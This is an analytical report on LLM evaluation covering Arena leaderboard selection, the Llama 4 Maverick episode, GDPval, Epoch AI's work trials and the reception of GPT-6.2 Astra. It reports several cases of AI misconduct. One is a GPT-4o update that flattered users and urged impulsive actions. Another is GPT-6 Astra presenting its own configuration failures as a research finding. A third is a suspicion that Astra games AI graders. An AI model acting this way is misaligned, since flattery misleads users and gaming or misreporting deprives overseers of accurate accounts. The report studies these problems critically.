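Real variants differ, so selection also finds some that people like more. If the true ratings of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best one will score about 34 points above the average, and roughly four fifths of that lead will be real. The rest will be due to chance, and the developer can remove it by collecting new votes on the chosen variant and ignoring the old votes.

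### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few large developers were choosing among variants in this way on Arena. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled about 5,800 battles to look for unreleased models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on Arena.

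In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting vision models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

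The two sides also disagreed about how much developers gain. The paper reports its simulation results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they chose arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

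A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. If 35% of votes are ties and each counts as half a win, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants will score about 11 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, it would score about 20 points too high. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked them.

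LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that gains of this kind are not a bias, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This answers the charge of statistical inflation well, but a gain that new voters would confirm can still have nothing to do with capability. A developer that tests 27 variants and keeps the voters' favourite may be selecting the most accurate or the most cheerful.

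The researchers also tested selection on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly called the gap ordinary noise, pointing out that the confidence intervals overlapped. Two identical models with intervals this wide would differ by about 12 points on average. But the researchers objected that a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this noise.

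They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Voters may really have preferred one version, but the researchers describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of what they obtained, so the 38-point gap may overstate the typical benefit.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Private tests also give developers data to train on, because their models receive the prompts that visitors write. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open", because LMArena's figure includes models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose training data and code are not fully public. The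 paper counts those separately, at 29.7%, which would bring its total for open models to 38.6%.

Developers can use old Arena prompts to prepare for new ones. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. This weakens the argument that nobody can train for Arena because its visitors keep asking new questions.

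To measure the benefit, the researchers gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
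|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that the experiment did not show such a gain on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of human voters. The researchers had relied on a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, which may not hold for models trained on Arena's own data. Feuer and colleagues had also found that LLM judges on a version of this test put little weight on factual errors. LMArena's objection is sound, and it is unknown how much these copies would have gained with human voters.

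The researchers concluded from the flat MMLU scores that the model had overfitted to Arena, meaning it had adapted to this one test without improving more generally. MMLU is too narrow to establish that, because a model that learns to write clearer explanations or better programs may get the same multiple-choice score as before. InstructGPT also became more useful without necessarily knowing more.

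### What Arena has changed

A month after the dispute, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 introduced a "provisional" label for the score of any model whose developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would remain until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models. The researchers had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

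In September 2025, LMArena extended the warning, now called "preliminary", to every model it had tested anonymously before release. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require "enough fresh votes" to remove the label but no longer specify a number. Developers who want a score for a model that is on Arena before its release must confirm in writing that they will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they release a different one.

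Developers may still test several variants and see the results privately. The researchers had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its policy also doesn't require it to discard votes cast before release. If Arena combined 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of any score inflation due to luck would remain after it removed the label.

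Arena has also added a leaderboard, Agent Arena, that depends less on votes. Since June 2026, it has used signals of how well a model's work went, such as whether users downloaded the files it made or had to ask again. Developers could optimise for these signals too, and the signals can be flawed. Until September 2026, the site's score for responding to corrections gave models credit for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit.

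### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) supported its claim of good value for money with an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model did not write expressive, emoji-filled answers like those of the experimental version.

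LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By April 12, the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

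Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

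A customer who chose Maverick for its Arena score would have downloaded a different version from the one Arena scored. The drop from 2nd to 32nd may exaggerate the difference in scores, because many models on the leaderboard had similar ones. Some of the drop could also be luck, if Meta chose the experimental version from its 27 private variants. But tuning is more likely to be the main cause, because the two versions answered in very different styles. The experimental version also did worse when Arena adjusted its ratings for emojis and tone.

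The case does not show that voters chose the less capable version. Testing that would require running both versions on the same questions with known answers, but Meta's announcement gives only an Arena score for the experimental chat version. That version may also have given more complete or better-explained answers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI used both training and selection for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision as part of a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then compared these in an A/B test, which gives different versions to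 different groups of users. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

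Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. But some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test to check this impression, and the company released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

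The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and complaints about flattery began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

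That previous version, known as GG, was also one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to it anyway because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. An update can therefore make a model both more capable and more flattering, and its win rate would combine the two effects.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testing by hand and might let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, which Willison quoted, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

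OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it colder. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

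The HH case is good evidence that users can prefer a version that its own developer soon judges worse. It does not show that HH was less capable, since HH had passed OpenAI's intelligence tests. It also does not show that most users disliked HH, because the complaints came from the most vocal users, and HH might have won another A/B test even after them. On HUMAINE, greater sycophancy gave a model only a small advantage, but that estimate comes from ordinary differences between answers and may not apply to a model trained heavily on approval.

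### Testing whether vote training made a model more useful

Training on predicted votes can also improve accuracy. It did when Chandna and colleagues repeated Wen and colleagues' story experiment with a reward model that could read the full stories. Training on votes is more likely to make a model accurate when the judge has enough information to recognise a right answer.

To find out how training on votes affects its own model, a developer could train one version with votes and an otherwise identical version without them, then compare the two in several ways. The invented results below show two possible outcomes.

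| Test of the version trained on votes | Mostly more likeable | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate with ordinary users, on prompts like those in training | 62% | 62% |
| Win rate with ordinary users, on new kinds of prompt | 60% | 60% |
| Win rate with experts who have time to check the answers | 50% | 59% |
| Change in success on realistic tasks with checkable results | 0 points | +6 points |
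| Win rate when users vote again after acting on the advice | 48% | 61% |

In both outcomes, the model keeps its lead on new prompts. New prompts can reveal memorised answers or overfitting to familiar questions, but flattery may work just as well on questions the model has never seen. New judges help only if they don't share the original voters' tastes. An LLM judge from another developer might reward the same confident tone, so the judges in the table are experts who check the answers. The checkable tasks should also resemble what users ask for. For a coding assistant, evaluators could use real requests and run the resulting programs.

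The final vote addresses OpenAI's problem with short-term feedback. People may like hearing praise for their business plan, then change their minds after a bank rejects it. Some users won't follow the advice or return to vote, so the developer should randomly assign users to the two versions and report how many came back.

The developer should run these tests on the finished model, because changes that look harmless separately can cause problems when combined, as they did in GPT-4o. It also has to keep some prompts and experts in reserve for the final measurement, because if it tests 27 variants with the same experts and releases their favourite, it has optimised for those experts' votes too.

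## Whether a lead carries over to professional work

Someone who uses a model at work needs its documents, programs and analyses to be good enough to use. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of professional tasks, to measure how close models come to that standard (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experts compared models' work with a human professional's without knowing which was which, so the win rate is against a person instead of a predecessor.

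### How GDPval works

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From these it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one. OpenAI published 220 tasks, five for each occupation, and the paper's scores come from these.

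Other experts in the same occupation see the request and the files, then rank the unlabelled products. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average, which is long enough to open a spreadsheet and check the sums. The experts could sometimes guess which model had produced the work, because Grok's output occasionally included its name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, so a model's score is based on 1,980 verdicts. Because those verdicts cover only 220 tasks, the margin of error around a score of 50% is between 2 and 7 points, depending on how similar the nine verdicts on each task are.

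Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The five-point gap makes the grader look slightly better than it is, because the experts' inconsistency lowers both figures. If we ignore ties and assume that every comparison is equally hard, each expert gives the verdict that most experts would give about 82% of the time, and the grader about 75%. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

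### Comparing two models through a human opponent

GDPval compares each model with professionals, so readers have to infer from two models' scores how a new model compares with its predecessor. Suppose the old model beats the professional on 40 of 100 tasks and the new one on 55, with no ties. The Bradley–Terry model converts those scores into an expected win rate of 65% for the new model over the old one.

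A direct contest could turn out very differently. Suppose the same 100 tasks divide up like this, and the experts rank all three products consistently:

| Who beat the professional | Tasks | Which model did better work |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new model | 25 | The new one |
| Only the old model | 10 | The old one |
| Both models | 30 | Unknown |
| Neither model | 35 | Unknown |

The new model would win at least 25 of the direct comparisons and could win as many as 90. The professional's work acts as a pass mark, so it separates the two models only when one passes and the other fails. If the old model writes a hopeless legal brief and the new one writes a nearly acceptable one, the GDPval score doesn't change, though any lawyer comparing the two briefs would choose the new model's.

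Comparing models with human professionals does have an advantage, because the professionals' work stays the same from one release to the next. A win rate over a predecessor uses a new opponent each time, so a developer could report 60% for five releases in a row without anyone learning how good the latest model's work is. The human comparison becomes less informative once models nearly always win, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggest then using strong models as the opponents instead. Artificial Analysis' version of the test already compares models with each other.

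### Appearance and accuracy in 2025

The best model in the original paper was Claude Opus 4.1, made by a competitor, Anthropic. Experts judged 47.6% of its products to be as good as the professional's or better. Opus did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost most often because of its formatting, and Opus because it had not followed the instructions.

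An accountant and an events planner could therefore have had good reason to choose different models, regardless of the overall scores. Some of the difference between occupations may come from the types of file they produce. Opus was stronger on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on plain text.

OpenAI reduced GPT-5's formatting errors without changing the model. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work for errors, look at an image of each page, avoid unusual characters and keep things short. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points.

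Those five points are hard to classify as either capability or taste. GPT-5's knowledge hadn't changed, and the experts were responding partly to how the files looked. But a client can't use a report covered in black squares, so appearance is often part of the job. The prompt also included an instruction to check for errors, which may account for some of the gain.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

Fortune (2025) reported at GPT-5.2's launch in December 2025 that the model met or exceeded the experts' standard on GDPval 70.9% of the time. GPT-5 had scored below Opus 4.1's 47.6%, so OpenAI's score rose by more than 23 points in about four months. Human experts made the judgments, according to AI News. The 70.9% includes ties, so if a fifth of the verdicts were ties, GPT-5.2 did better than the professional in only about 51% of comparisons.

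By November 2026, OpenAI had moved to a second version of the test. The blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "v2 (internal)" among the benchmarks OpenAI reported for its GPT-6.2 models. A score on the new version can't be compared with GPT-5.2's 70.9% unless OpenAI also runs an older model on it, and outsiders can't repeat an internal test.

Critics also dispute which work such a test should cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many tasks can't justify the price of a top model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes it more useful for tracking the most advanced models, but less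 useful to an estate agent deciding whether to upgrade. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, came first on GDPx overall, but Kan and colleagues rated it poor at software engineering.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's scores and its reception

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents the model and a cheaper one as "a new standard for professional work". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. It also gained nine points on a test of scientific work. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that it was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and three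 points behind it on Artificial Analysis' index.

Many early testers did not enjoy working with GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes complaints that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too soon and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. One tester reportedly spent days trying to improve a coding project that ended up performing worse than before. Other testers praised Astra for spotting problems other models had missed and finding unconventional solutions.

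OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in later releases. Thibault Sottiaux, also of OpenAI, said the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before the launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. If so, those reviewers tested an earlier version of the model than the one customers received.

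The late changes probably don't explain all of the complaints. Mowshowitz waited ten days after the launch to review Astra, so that people had time to use it, and still found most of the feedback negative. But he did not separate users of the final version from those who had only tried an earlier one. OpenAI could check how much the changes matter by asking the dissatisfied testers to repeat their assignments with both versions, without telling them which is which.

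None of these reports gives a controlled win rate. The testers knew which model they were using and chose their own tasks, and some may have been comparing Astra with Fable 5.2 rather than GPT-6 Astra. People who had a bad experience may also be more likely to post. The reports are therefore weaker evidence of user preferences than GPT-5.6's low ranking on HUMAINE, where participants compared the models blind. Astra might still win a blind comparison with its predecessor.

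But the complaints are about more than taste. Abandoning an assignment is a failure by any standard, and the unhappy coding tester's experience is consistent with Astra's poor result on software engineering in GDPx. Mowshowitz argues that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

Professional benchmarks can easily miss a weakness like that. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's requests contain all the necessary background and that the model gets no chance to ask questions or take corrections. They note that finding out what needs doing is often part of a real job. Models did worse on GDPval when the requests contained less context. If a new model became better at carrying out complete briefs but worse at handling vague ones, its benchmark scores would rise even though its users would have reason to complain.

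Mowshowitz also suspects that Astra is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This could raise its scores on AI-graded tests without making its work more useful. Human experts could check whether this has happened by re-grading a sample of the work.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The report is dated November 17, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

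In an earlier round of the trial, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and planning research projects. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

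Epoch marked the models' work against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee's. In October, the leaders were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessors of the two leading models in the November trial. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that both met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

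Hong and colleagues warn that 65% may overstate the models' progress, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Much of that work could have been competent, but its conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

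Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to see its point, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment.

The trial's choice of tasks makes the models look worse over time than they are. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, it will keep finding that no model meets the standard on the rest. Eleven tasks from one research organisation also can't represent office work as a whole. Still, Epoch's staff know better than most outside graders what work they would accept from a colleague.

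### Better than a predecessor or good enough to use

A win rate over a predecessor depends on how good the older model was, but whether a model meets Epoch's requirements does not. A new model could win 90% of comparisons because its reports have two serious errors where the old model's had six, and Epoch would still reject both models' reports.

A modest win rate can also accompany a large practical gain. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard that a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The best agent scored only 2.5% when the index first appeared, though the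 newer models also had better supporting software.

Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Suppose a judge compared their work directly, always chose the acceptable result when only one was acceptable, and otherwise chose at random. Fable 5's win rate would be

50% + (15.8% − 8.3%) / 2 ≈ 54%

A client who saw only the 54% win rate might not upgrade, even though the new model would finish nearly twice as many projects. Both models fail on most projects, and the client can't learn which one finishes more by comparing two failed attempts.

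How often a model matches a professional also depends on the type of work. Experts judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as a professional in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, while the later GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. In both tests, a model passes if its work is at least as good as a professional's, but GDPval's tasks are mostly self-contained office work with a complete brief, while the freelance projects include 3D design, video and audio.

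### What a preferred model does for someone's working day

Researchers can tell whether the preferred model also helps people do better work only if they record both the preference and the outcome on the same tasks, and few studies have done this. Wen and colleagues recorded both in a programming experiment, but their participants were students checking short programs. DSArena's data-analysis projects are closer to ordinary work, though an analysis can run without errors and still reach the wrong conclusion.

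Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time that models could save, but they did not observe anyone saving it. In their main scenario, a professional asks a model for the work, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if no attempt is satisfactory. With a single attempt, and ignoring the time the model takes, the expected time is

hours = r + (1 − p) × h

where r is the time needed for the review, h is the time the job takes by hand, and p is the chance that the model's work is acceptable. The table uses seven hours for the job and one hour for the review, close to GDPval's averages for doing a task and grading a comparison.

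| Chance that the work is acceptable | Expected hours | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.65 | 0.65 hours lost |
| 10% | 7.3 | 0.3 hours lost |
| 30% | 5.9 | 1.1 hours saved |
| 70% | 3.1 | 3.9 hours saved |

The model saves time only if its work is acceptable more than one time in seven, and a win rate doesn't show whether it meets that threshold. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor in 70% of comparisons but raises the chance of acceptable work only from 5% to 10%. The professional would be right to prefer the new model but would still finish sooner without either one. If the chance instead rose from 10% to 30% with the same win rate, upgrading would turn a loss of time into a saving.

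The formula undervalues unfinished work. A professional can often correct a flawed draft in less time than starting again would take, and Hong and colleagues say that output which fails their standard can still be helpful. The formula also overvalues work with hidden errors, because it assumes that the reviewer notices every serious fault. A hurried reviewer might have passed GPT-6 Astra's flawed experiment, and the later losses would have far outweighed the hour or two saved.

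A developer could test whether a lead carries over to professional work by giving professionals their usual assignments and randomly choosing the new or old model for each one, with the names hidden. It would record how long the person took to reach a finished product, including corrections, and whether the client or manager accepted it. For code, it would also record whether the program passed its tests and whether the team was still using it a month later. Each person would use both models, on different assignments, and then say which they preferred.

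Other experts could compare the two models' unedited work on a sample of the same assignments, as in GDPval. If the new model wins those comparisons but people finish no sooner with it, its advantage may be in something they can fix quickly, such as the layout. If people finish sooner but say they prefer the old model, the new one may be tiring to work with, as many of Astra's testers found. The developer should take the hours from work logs, because a pleasant session with a model may feel shorter than it was.
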